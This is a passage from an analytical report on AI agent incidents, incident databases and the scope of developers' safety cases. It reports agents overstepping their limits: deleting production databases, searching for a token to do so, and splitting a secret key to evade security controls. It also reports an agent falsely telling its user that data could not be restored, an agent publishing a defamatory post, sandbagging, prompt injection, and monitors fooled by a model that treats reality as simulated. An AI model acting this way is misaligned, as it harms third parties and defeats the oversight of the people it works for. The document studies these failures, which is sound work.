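Detection was fastest where agents caused unusual traffic on a network. Firewalls and monitoring tools look for such traffic, and they raised alarms about ROME and OpenAI's agents, although people were slow to understand the alarms. The Philadelphia tip was a polite message in a web form. It set off no alarm because it looked like normal use of the page, and it went unnoticed in a log for ten weeks.

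Anthropic discovered most of its cases only by going back and searching for them. It began its review on 23 July and had identified three break-ins by the next day. The earliest dated from April, so the information had been available for up to three months. The review missed a set of transcripts that staff noticed in August while collecting files for METR, an outside evaluation group. That set contained the January break-in, by then about seven months old.

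Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2 percent, for signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. The search found the same four break-ins again and nothing of similar or greater severity. Anthropic announced this on 9 September and found the homicide tip nineteen days later. The two results are compatible, because the company considers the tip much less severe. But they show how much a search's results depend on what reviewers look for, since a reviewer looking for stolen passwords has little reason to flag a form that anybody may fill in.

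Automated monitors have a related weakness. A monitor that relies on an agent's account of its environment will count real harm as zero if the agent mistakes that environment for a simulation. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught the earlier cases. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught them reliably. Another kind, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated.

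Developers usually told victims within days of understanding what they had found. Anthropic identified three break-ins on 24 July and contacted the companies on 27 July, though it initially failed to reach one of them. OpenAI told Hugging Face a day after it noticed suspicious activity. The police waited 81 days to hear, but Anthropic itself did not know for the first 72. OpenAI is notifying those affected by smaller cases in stages, as it verifies each one. Rules requiring faster disclosure would therefore have shortened most of these delays only slightly, while routinely reading the logs could have shortened them a great deal.

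The victims could seldom fill the gap. Hugging Face noticed its intruder, but the first two companies that Anthropic reached had not noticed theirs, and the police learned of the tip from its sender. Victims who did not know about an injury could not have sued over it, and the same was true of the supplier whose price list leaked. If Anthropic had not searched its logs and published the result, the tip would have looked like any other anonymous message whose sender never followed up.

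Developers also choose what to search for and what to publish, so their reports are an uncertain guide to the total number of incidents. A company that searches more thoroughly will appear to have more of them. Anthropic has given METR access to transcripts and staff for an outside investigation that will last at least eight weeks, and OpenAI has engaged METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, to assess the Hugging Face case.

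### Whether a test without safeguards counts

Most of the break-ins happened when a developer had deliberately removed protections and told a model to attack something, so these tests may be weak evidence of how products behave. OpenAI reports that the guardrails in its products would have detected the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to conduct a cyberattack. It found that the safeguards against cyberattacks in Claude Fable 5, a model on general release, would have blocked all three of the break-ins it studied in depth. Another safeguard, for autonomous work in its coding product, would have blocked two of them.

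This is a good objection to using the cases as a forecast. An owner who wants to know how often a purchasing agent will break into a supplier's computers learns almost nothing from a model that was told to break into computers. Newer models also seem to behave better. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 case as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two later models did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic is cautious about that comparison because the later models took such actions only after stating that the setting was simulated, which this time was true.

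However, the objection does not apply to the people who were harmed. Security Affairs' *A New Claude’s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* points out that the test setting may be little comfort to the security company whose systems the model entered. The company's credentials were real, as were the deleted records and the users' images. To an outsider, the developer is another owner running an agent, and it runs a great many. The 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's search cover only part of what one company's models did.

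A missing cyber safeguard also does not explain every case. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a product that businesses can buy, and its task in July was to do small jobs on web pages, which is close to what customers use agents for. No one had told it to attack anything. A safeguard against cyberattacks is not designed to block a sentence typed into a public form, so the commercial product might well have sent the same tip. The user images and the agent spam also seem to have come more from agents using outside websites as convenient tools than from missing safeguards. These less dramatic cases are probably a better guide to what a deployed agent might do, although reports from ordinary users are more direct evidence.

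Lawmakers have so far tended to treat tests separately. On 23 July, US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, citing the Hugging Face intrusion as an example of the danger. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on a government order. It would also require them to report a short list of events, such as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that these would count only if they happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The draft is dated 13 July, before the intrusion became public. As written, it might not have required OpenAI to report the intrusion, because the agents were taking a test.

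## Incidents in everyday use, and what incident databases count

Reported harm from agents in everyday use is usually far below ten deaths or $100 million. In February 2026 an agent attacked a volunteer's reputation, and in 2025 and 2026 two others deleted databases that businesses relied on. Several organisations collect such cases, but they count them so differently that one total can be six times another.

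### An attack on a volunteer

An agent that called itself MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, free software for drawing charts in Python. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, turned it down because the project requires a human to take part in new contributions. According to Willison (2026), the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

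Shambaugh estimates in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to its post. He had set the task aside for beginners, and had spent longer describing it than he would have spent making the change himself. The maintainers later decided that the improvement wasn't worth accepting from anyone.

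Then the technology news site Ars Technica covered the story and quoted Shambaugh as saying things he had never said. His blog blocks AI programs from reading it, and he guesses that a chatbot invented the quotations when it couldn't open the page. Ars Technica took the article down and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations.

A spending cap would have recorded the cost of generating one blog post, probably a few cents. The agent's owner had instead limited its access. The owner later came forward anonymously and, according to Shambaugh's account, reproduced by Longterm Wiki, said the agent ran on a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the owner's personal data from leaking. This limit seems to have worked, but it protected only the owner and not Shambaugh, because the agent could publish on its own website without touching anything the sandbox guarded.

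The owner also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did. The owner left the agent running for six days after the attack. Nobody outside knows for certain whether the owner told it to retaliate. Shambaugh thinks the owner may have, or that the attack may have grown out of the file that defines the agent's personality, which the agent can edit. He argues that the difference matters little, since the agent was willing to write the post either way. But it matters a good deal for predicting what agents do unprompted. The meter would not have counted the harm in either case.

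### Screenshots and a key in pieces

Leaks are harder to document. Mawson (2026) reports in *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* that AI coding agents uploaded internal screenshots to GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. In another case, an OpenAI agent published a secret access key there while trying to get another team's work, and split the key into pieces to evade security controls.

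Neither upload necessarily cost any money. An access limit might not have helped either, because an agent that writes software often needs permission to upload to GitHub. A leakage bound would at least have counted the pieces of the key together, but a key is usually short enough to fit within almost any practical limit.

Researchers demonstrated EchoLeak, the leak with the best public analysis. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) examines this flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, 365 Copilot. A prompt injection in an email could make Copilot give away confidential data without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it, so the case shows that data could leak this way but does not show that anyone lost data.

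AIMultiple, an industry research firm, lists 15 incidents of exposed data or failed access control, the smallest class in its catalogue of agent failures. But many leaks probably go unnoticed, since a leak is much easier to overlook than a deleted database. Common causes include open sharing links and weak passwords, which were a problem long before agents.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was testing an agent from the programming platform Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing in the live system should change. The agent deleted the live database anyway, along with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

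The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. He tried anyway and got it back, according to Vanlightly. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, offered a refund and promised to separate test databases from live ones, SFist (2025) reported. A refund returns what the customer paid Replit, which a spending meter would have recorded. It does not cover the time Lemkin spent recovering the data, and he would have lost far more if he had believed the agent.

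The second deletion affected people further removed from the agent. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine job in the company's test environment when it found that some login details didn't match. The founder, Crane, describes what followed in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post written about 30 hours later. The agent decided to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume, searched for a token that would let it, and found one in an unrelated file. The company had created that token to manage web addresses, without knowing that it could also delete live data. The agent then deleted the production database and its backups with a single command, which took nine seconds.

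On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the drivers who arrived to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some newer customers were still being billed although their accounts no longer existed.

The hosting company, Railway, later recovered all of PocketOS's data, and Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, reports that PocketOS is running again. But the recovery could not undo Saturday's disruption for the rental firms, which had never chosen to use an agent.

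Deleting storage costs nothing and usually lowers a hosting bill, so a spending meter would have recorded no loss, and perhaps a saving. A permissions check would also have allowed the deletion, since the token was valid and Railway's system treated the command like any other. The agent started with a job in the test environment and gained control of the live one along the way. That control is the changed quantity described in the first section. A narrower token would have prevented this deletion.

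Railway gave anyone who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the programming interface, which the agent used, took effect at once. Tom's Hardware quotes Railway as saying that the delay now covers both. This was a plain failure of complete mediation, because the safeguard covered one route to the data but not another.

### What two databases accept

Anyone who wants to know how often such incidents happen will probably turn to an incident database. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public and has human editors. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that works largely without human editors. The table draws on the editors' rules in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) and on the monitor's method as of September 2025, described in the OECD's *Overview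 and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident | An alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system | An event in which an AI system leads to actual harm; the monitor lists potential harm separately, as a hazard |
| Source of cases | Submissions backed by at least one public source | News articles |
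| Who classifies them | Human editors | Language models |
| Later news about the same event | Editors attach it to the existing incident | An article that appears more than four days later is likely to become a separate event |

Editors of the AI Incident Database ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The system need not be an agent, so the total number of incidents doesn't measure what agents do. In September 2026, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* displayed incident 1697, which concerned a former police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reader to track a woman.

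The OECD monitor adds cases much faster than the AI Incident Database. Its software processes about 1,000 AI-related events a day and identifies around ten incidents or hazards, though the same description also gives an average of 30. Even ten a day would be 3,650 a year, more than twice the highest incident number in the AI Incident Database. Much of that gap must come from how the two collect cases, since both cover the same world.

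Speed also affects what the records contain. When an event enters the OECD's monitor, a language model writes a summary from three leading articles. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) still listed "significant data loss" in November, long after Railway had recovered the data. The record names businesses and consumers as affected but gives no figure for either group's losses.

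The human editors handle corrections better because they can revise a description when new facts change the story. The entry on the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page groups several reports of the Replit deletion under one number and includes the agent's false claim about restoring the data. But coverage depends on how many editors there are and what people send them.

### From 30 incidents to 188

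The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database covers only autonomous agents. By October 2026, when Mawson wrote about it, it had recorded 30 incidents since 2022, including deleted files and databases, break-ins, unauthorised financial transactions and agents that interfered with shutdown controls. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts only damage that involved no attacker, and reports 188 cases.

Cyera's count is higher even though it excludes attacks. Cyera may accept less serious damage, draw on more sources, or split one episode into several cases. Crane's post lists examples of what a wider search would find, such as complaints on Cursor's user forum about destructive commands that users had forbidden. A database that relies on press coverage would miss most of these. Cyera also sells software for guarding AI agents, so it has a commercial reason to look hard for failures, though its list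 can still be accurate.

Splitting one episode into several incidents can greatly increase a database's total. Mawson describes OpenAI's disclosure about user images as 53 cases, one for each image, although it could equally count as one. If the Vienna database lists the disclosure once, counting each image separately would raise its total from 30 to 82 without any new harm.

Definitions of an incident differ just as much on harm to reputation. False statements about real people or firms make up the largest category in AIMultiple's catalogue. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* records what agents did and "is not a list of things models said". The two lists could therefore give readers very different impressions of how often agents defame people.

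Combining the lists adds a risk of double counting. Heute's *Wenn KI versagt* (2026) describes a new platform, ai-incidents.eu, that pools 25,824 records from seven international sources. An event that appears in all seven would produce seven records unless somebody merged them. Separate trackers also don't always provide independent evidence. An MIT tracker applies a language model to reports from the AI Incident Database, so it can sort those cases in new ways but can't confirm that they are typical.

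### Why a count is not a rate

Suppose agents perform N tasks, a share h of those tasks harms somebody, and a share d of the harms reaches a database. The number of recorded incidents is then

$$R = N \times h \times d$$

An incident database gives only the number of recorded harms, which isn't enough to calculate how often agents cause harm. With 30 recorded incidents and an invented figure of one billion tasks, the rate is about one harm in 33 million tasks if every harm is recorded. If only one in a thousand is recorded, agents caused 30,000 harms, or about one in 33,000 tasks.

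Trends in incident counts are also hard to interpret. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents, and two years later the database's numbering had passed 1,690. AI use grew enormously over the same period, so the rate of harm per task could well have fallen. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to treat incident counts as safety rates without a measure of how much people used the systems.

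According to the front page of the OECD's incident monitor, incidents have been getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The share corrects for journalists writing more about AI in general, but it is a poor measure of safety. A month full of product launches would lower it even if agents did as much damage as the month before. Anthropic's search of its own tests for break-ins is far more useful in this respect, because Anthropic knew how many runs there were.

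The reporting share d also varies between victims. Shambaugh had a blog, Lemkin had a large audience, and Crane ended his post by inviting reporters to contact him. All three understood at once what had happened, whereas the supplier whose price list leaked would have nothing to report. Atherton and McGregor expect rich countries, well-known companies and English-language news to be overrepresented, and harm inside private organisations to be missing.

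Some investigators search for traces of agent activity instead of waiting for news. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* publishes unusual agent activity on the public internet. In October 2026 it carried a volunteer's report on what appeared to be agents searching old newspapers across five archives. Nobody had identified the agents' model or operator. A second report described agents trying to get past websites' bot checks during benchmark runs, though there was no proof that they had succeeded. This method can find cases in which no victim has complained, but only where the traces are public.

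### The limits that worked

None of the databases is a good source on how often caps succeed. The AI Incident Database's rules define a near harm as an event that something outside the system stopped, such as a transfer to a fraudster that a bank employee halts. The rules usually exclude cases where the system's own safeguard worked as designed, such as a robot detecting its own dangerous movement and shutting down.

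By the same reasoning, if a spending cap blocked an agent's attempt to pay $50,000 to a fraudulent supplier, the database would usually have no entry for it, and the owner would have little reason to tell a journalist. The published record therefore over-represents failures, and a shortage of success stories is not evidence that caps don't work. Enkrypt AI's registry is more promising because it records, for each incident, whether a safeguard existed and whether it held, though it could still include only the successes that somebody disclosed.

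### Harm that has no date

Persuasion is hard to record in these databases even when everyone agrees that it happened. An entry in the AI Incident Database needs an event with an identifiable victim, and the editors file studies that report only a general pattern separately, as "issues". The editors also apply a test of causation, which is hard to meet for any one person. The donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues gave good evidence that talking to an AI made people give more on average, but it can't show which listeners would otherwise have kept their money, so it provides no single case to record.

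The database accepts some attempts to influence people, such as a fake video of a candidate that leads to an official complaint, or a propaganda campaign with known targets and documented harm. In each case, an investigator can identify something false or secret. An investigator would find nothing comparable if an assistant slightly changed the opinions of a million users through ordinary conversation, or if its users gradually stopped checking its advice. The attack on Shambaugh counts as one incident with him as the victim, and the commenters who believed the agent would probably not count as victims.

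### What a useful report contains

Ezell and colleagues argue that public databases also lack the details needed to explain why an incident happened. They distinguish three kinds of cause. *System factors* come from how developers built the agent, and *contextual factors* come from its task, tools and surroundings. *Cognitive errors* are visible mistakes in how the agent handled information or chose an action. All three seem to have contributed to the incident at PocketOS. The rules against destructive commands were only text that the model could disregard, the token gave far too much access, and the agent assumed that the deletion would affect only the test environment.

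To establish such causes, they want a report to include:

- activity logs, with private material removed, that cover what the agent was told, what it read and what it did;
- the exact model and version, along with its settings;
- the tools the agent could use, what those tools allowed, and what access they required.

Developers should also keep fuller records for investigators, including how the agent gained access to each tool. A record of that access would have led investigators directly to the misplaced token.

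Crane supplied a surprising amount of this himself, including the model's name, the command and where the token came from. He also quoted the agent's "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken. The confession is weaker evidence than the command because a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. In the matplotlib case, no single developer could have supplied a complete log because the owner regularly switched between companies.

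The proposed list is better suited to finding causes than to measuring harm. An investigator with every log from PocketOS would still have to ask the rental firms how many drivers left without a car.

Developers now provide part of what Ezell and colleagues asked for. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of incidents in their own tests, with dates, causes and corrections that a short database entry leaves out. Public information about the Replit, PocketOS and matplotlib cases comes mostly from victims, an anonymous owner and the platforms involved.

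European law may reveal more. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, and a 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice called for these reports to include the chain of events and an analysis of root causes. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes a report that OpenAI submitted although the Act may not have required it. A companion article, *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026), notes that OpenAI has no standard of its own for reporting misbehaviour and that another case fell below the Act's threshold. These reports go to the authorities, so they may help regulators find causes without adding anything to the public databases.

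A report can also come after the developer has deleted its copy of the log. In 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules, while some business customers could arrange for it to store nothing. An email with a price list attached looks like ordinary work and might never be flagged, so the developer's copy could already be gone if the supplier took two months to notice that its rival was quoting lower prices.

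## How safety cases and risk frameworks define their scope

Before developers train or release a model, they may argue that it is safe enough to do so. The most formal such argument is a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its *scope* is the harms, systems, settings and period it covers. A safety case does not count harms outside its scope, just as a limit measured in dollars does not count an email the agent sends, and usually nobody has looked for evidence about those harms either.

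### From one claim to the evidence

Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants and aircraft. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique of how AI researchers have adopted the method, traces it back to 1965. By the standard definition, a safety case is an argument that must show a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. A safety case for one reactor therefore doesn't cover another reactor of the same design on a floodplain.

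The manufacturer could write a small safety case for his purchasing agent:

- The top claim is that the agent will not spend more than $500.
- The setting is one payment account, used to buy packaging, with the present model and tools.
- The sub-claims are that every payment passes through the meter, that the meter adds correctly, and that the agent cannot change the limit.
- The evidence is a test in which the agent attempts 1,000 payments over the limit and the meter refuses them all.
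- The known objections, which specialists call *defeaters*, include the possibility that a supplier lets the agent buy on credit.

This safety case does not cover email, so the agent could leak the price list even if the whole case were sound. If the top claim were that the agent will not seriously harm anyone it deals with, the manufacturer would need sub-claims about messages, reviews and confidential files. His 1,000 payments would support only a small part of that argument, and he would probably have no evidence for the rest.

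In early work on safety cases for AI, the top claim was about catastrophe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured rationale that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The developer first describes the AI system and its setting, then specifies which outcomes would be unacceptable. The remaining steps all concern those outcomes. The developer justifies the assumptions about the setting, breaks the system into parts, and assesses the risk from each part and from the parts together.

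Clymer and colleagues distinguish four arguments for safety. A developer can argue that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy although it could do harm, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisors vouch for it. The inability argument came first in practice. In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, worked one out for cyberattacks:

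1. The developer describes ways in which somebody could do serious damage with the model's help. These are the *risk models*.
2. For each one, the developer picks *proxy tasks*, which are tests that stand in for the real attack.
3. The developer decides how to run the tests, including what tools the model gets.
4. If the model fails the tests, the developer concludes that it could not provide the help.

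Each step depends on the one before, so developers don't test for a kind of harm that is missing from their risk models. If the risk models cover only attacks on power stations and hospitals, the developer will test whether the AI model can find flaws in well-defended software, but not whether it makes things up when it fills in a form.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an inability argument that, like developers' existing frameworks, considers only catastrophic risks from certain dangerous capabilities. The paper warns that such a case might not be sufficient or sound even for near-term systems. Even so, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report both rely on this paper and another from 2024 to define a safety case. A scope that companies had chosen for their own frameworks thus became a common starting point for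 people outside those companies.

An inability argument can make a convincing case that a model is too weak to bring down a power grid, but it has an obvious gap for the harms in this report because almost any model can write a false accusation.

### Eight claims about Claude

In October 2025, Anthropic published something close to a safety case, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). It concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of misaligned autonomous actions that contribute substantially to later catastrophes. That claim is narrow because "misaligned" leaves out ordinary mistakes, "autonomous" leaves out harm that a user asks for, and "catastrophes" leaves out everything smaller. The leak of the price list might not even count as misaligned. The evaluation group METR noted in its outside review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer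 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), that Anthropic also applied the conclusion to future models within a specified scope.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, is much longer, at 186 pages. It covers the period up to 15 July and takes up three threats: misalignment in high-stakes settings, AI that automates AI research, and help with chemical or biological weapons. The analysis of misalignment focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2", with a page or so for other models. It rests on eight claims, which in condensed form are:

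1. The models probably lack strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without detection.
2. The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about is low.
3. Severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour without Anthropic knowing is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low.
5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the known and context-dependent kinds.
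6. Safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent one from the unknown, pervasive kind.
7. The threat modelling is sufficient.
8. The risk that somebody deliberately builds misalignment into a model is low.

Claim 7 corresponds to the assumption in several of the proofs that a list of dangerous events is complete. If the report considers the wrong threats, its conclusion about risk can be false even if all the other claims are true. Anthropic spends about two pages on Claim 7, compared with nine on the first claim and twelve on the third. Page counts are a crude measure, and it may be harder to say much about threats nobody has thought of. But the argument for completeness is also where a developer would have to explain why it left out a kind of harm. A separate section, about a page long, covers considerations outside the scope of the misalignment analysis.

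The report separately covers a gradual harm called "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms slightly across many tasks, so that no single failure looks serious. Safety cases can therefore handle harms that accumulate. Anthropic includes this one because it could lead to a catastrophe, for instance if a model kept doing slightly poor safety research.

In August, Anthropic also raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", though it said the evidence could still support the older rating. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argues that another disclosure in the report was more serious. Anthropic uses programs called classifiers to screen a model's conversations and block help with biological weapons. It first released models with this protection in May 2025, but the classifiers did not run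 on its contractors' chats until April 2026. An argument that the classifiers make a model safe applies only where they run, so it did not cover the contractors' chats during those eleven months. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions had the same weakness, because it covered the website but not the programming interface.

### What the outside reviewers agreed to

METR has reviewed two parts of the August report. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that, as a best guess, the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples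 left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the severity of the published criticism suggests that this veto power had little effect.

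METR's agreement depends heavily on the first of the eight claims. That claim is an inability argument like those of 2024, and it stops holding when models improve. Anthropic lists as a limitation that capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), concerns AI that automates research. METR had much more access to private data for this review, published in November, and agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that the February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for the same threat.

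Anthropic revised its thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons between the February and August reports. Such revisions can be reasonable, because early thresholds are often badly worded, but anyone who compares two ratings first has to check whether they are based on the same threshold.

Outside evaluators also choose a scope. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during a single month. It covered rogue deployments, meaning agents that run without their developer's knowledge or permission. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), an analysis of that report, METR expressly excluded ways AI might indirectly undermine human control. This exclusion matters to anyone worried about persuasion or about people who stop checking an AI's advice.

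### A review at every stage

OpenAI is less far along with safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because a new AI model's behaviour can be harder to predict than an aircraft's. The initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment. The safety case would assess a training run, so it would apply months before any customer gave the model a payment card.

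OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November and covers a model's whole life. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) describes its three stages. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. In internal deployment, employees use the model for real work, and it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment, on classifiers and on monitoring. External deployment adds outside tests for the most capable models before release, and investigations of suspicious users afterwards. Before a model can move to the next stage, both it and its safeguards must pass a safety review.

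Staged reviews help when a limit would otherwise be checked only once. OpenAI treats the move from research to internal use as a large change in risk and reassesses the model, because an agent that was harmless in a closed environment may cause harm once it has access to Slack.

The company also watches for different things at each stage. During internal deployment, it gives special weight to data leaving the company and to confidential information reaching unauthorised recipients. After release, its investigators look for users engaged in cyberattacks, biological weapons or *distillation* (training a rival model on this one's output), and for signs of misalignment in the model. Both lists include dangers to outsiders as well as several to OpenAI, but an agent that sends one customer's supplier data to another firm would be easy to miss.

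OpenAI's rules for incidents are broader than its rules for release. If a safeguard fails, the company investigates even if nobody was harmed, and it discloses the failure where possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose a case for publication, and an internal safety group settles disagreements. These rules cover incidents that would not meet a threshold set in deaths or dollars. On 20 September, for example, an agent in training used a misconfigured part of the network to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, a person began investigating three minutes later, and staff stopped the work after two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

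OpenAI wrote the third document, its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, to meet the requirements of California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, so it is the closest of the three to a legal definition of scope.

| | Anthropic's August report | OpenAI's November document | OpenAI's governance framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms | Catastrophes from misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical or biological weapons | Misalignment, cyber and biological misuse, distillation, leaks of company data | Severe harm from cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; loss of control |
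| Actors | Models acting on their own; people who want weapons; anyone who deliberately misaligns a model | Models and malicious users | Models and malicious users |
| Deployments | Anthropic's own use and customers' use | Research, internal use and release | Release; internal use only in some cases where a model might get around oversight |
| Period | Up to 15 July 2026 | Practice as of 18 November 2026 | Ongoing, with a decision on updates for the most capable models every six months |
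| Left out | Harm short of catastrophe | Persuasion, which is not among the misuses that investigators look for | Most internal use; manipulation has no risk tiers |

The governance framework also requires OpenAI to document why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. This is a sensible way to handle capabilities that change after launch. It does not extend the list of harms, because the justification covers only risks already in scope.

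### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must also result from the model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, evading its developer's or user's control, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to murder, assault, extortion or theft.

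OpenAI's governance framework uses nearly the same figures, more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion, but introduces them with "including", so they are examples of severe harm and not strictly a minimum. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's own rulebook since April 2025, sets a much higher threshold for severe harm of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophe differently.

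The Preparedness Framework has still had practical effects. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the associated risks before releasing a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold, and a model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI first rated a model Critical in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, because Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. An internal group recommends which safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees those leaders. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that another version of the framework was in preparation.

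Both the law and the governance framework attach the $1 billion to a *single incident*, and for agents this phrase may matter more than the figure. Let Hᵢ be the harm from incident i, and T the threshold for a catastrophe. A safety case of this kind supports a claim such as

$$\Pr\Big(\max_i H_i \ge T\Big) \le \varepsilon$$

which means that the chance of any one incident reaching the threshold is at most some small ε. This places no limit on the sum of the Hᵢ. The manufacturer's agent did $35,000 of unmetered harm. About 28,600 such incidents would do $1 billion of harm between them, and each would still be less than one twenty-eight-thousandth of a catastrophe. If a million firms ran similar agents, fewer than 3 percent of them would need to have such a week.

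Lost business may not count as property damage, so if there were a total, the supplier's $20,000 might not count towards it.

These definitions matter more as lawmakers rely on them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, note that new legislation increasingly treats such frameworks as a means of outside accountability and builds them into reporting requirements. Comparisons between companies can also hide differences in scope. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broader set of evaluations and its work with external testers. Those are reasonable things to reward, but a company can rank highly by testing only the usual categories thoroughly.

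### Where persuasion went

OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a beta from December 2023, but dropped it in the April 2025 version. To be tracked, a risk now has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Influence that builds up over months will usually not meet the last criterion, since people can in principle change their minds back. The slow growth of reliance in Oberman's model would not meet it for the same reason.

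OpenAI now addresses the risk of persuasion outside the framework, through measures such as its rules on political campaigning and its investigations of influence operations. But the framework has no High threshold for persuasion because it no longer tracks that category, so no test result for persuasion can hold back a release under the framework.

OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 includes harmful manipulation again, probably because the European code requires it. The definition covers strategic distortion of human behaviour, and the examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. The approach "remains exploratory", and the framework has no capability tiers for manipulation, although it has three each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is a better defence than testing before release.

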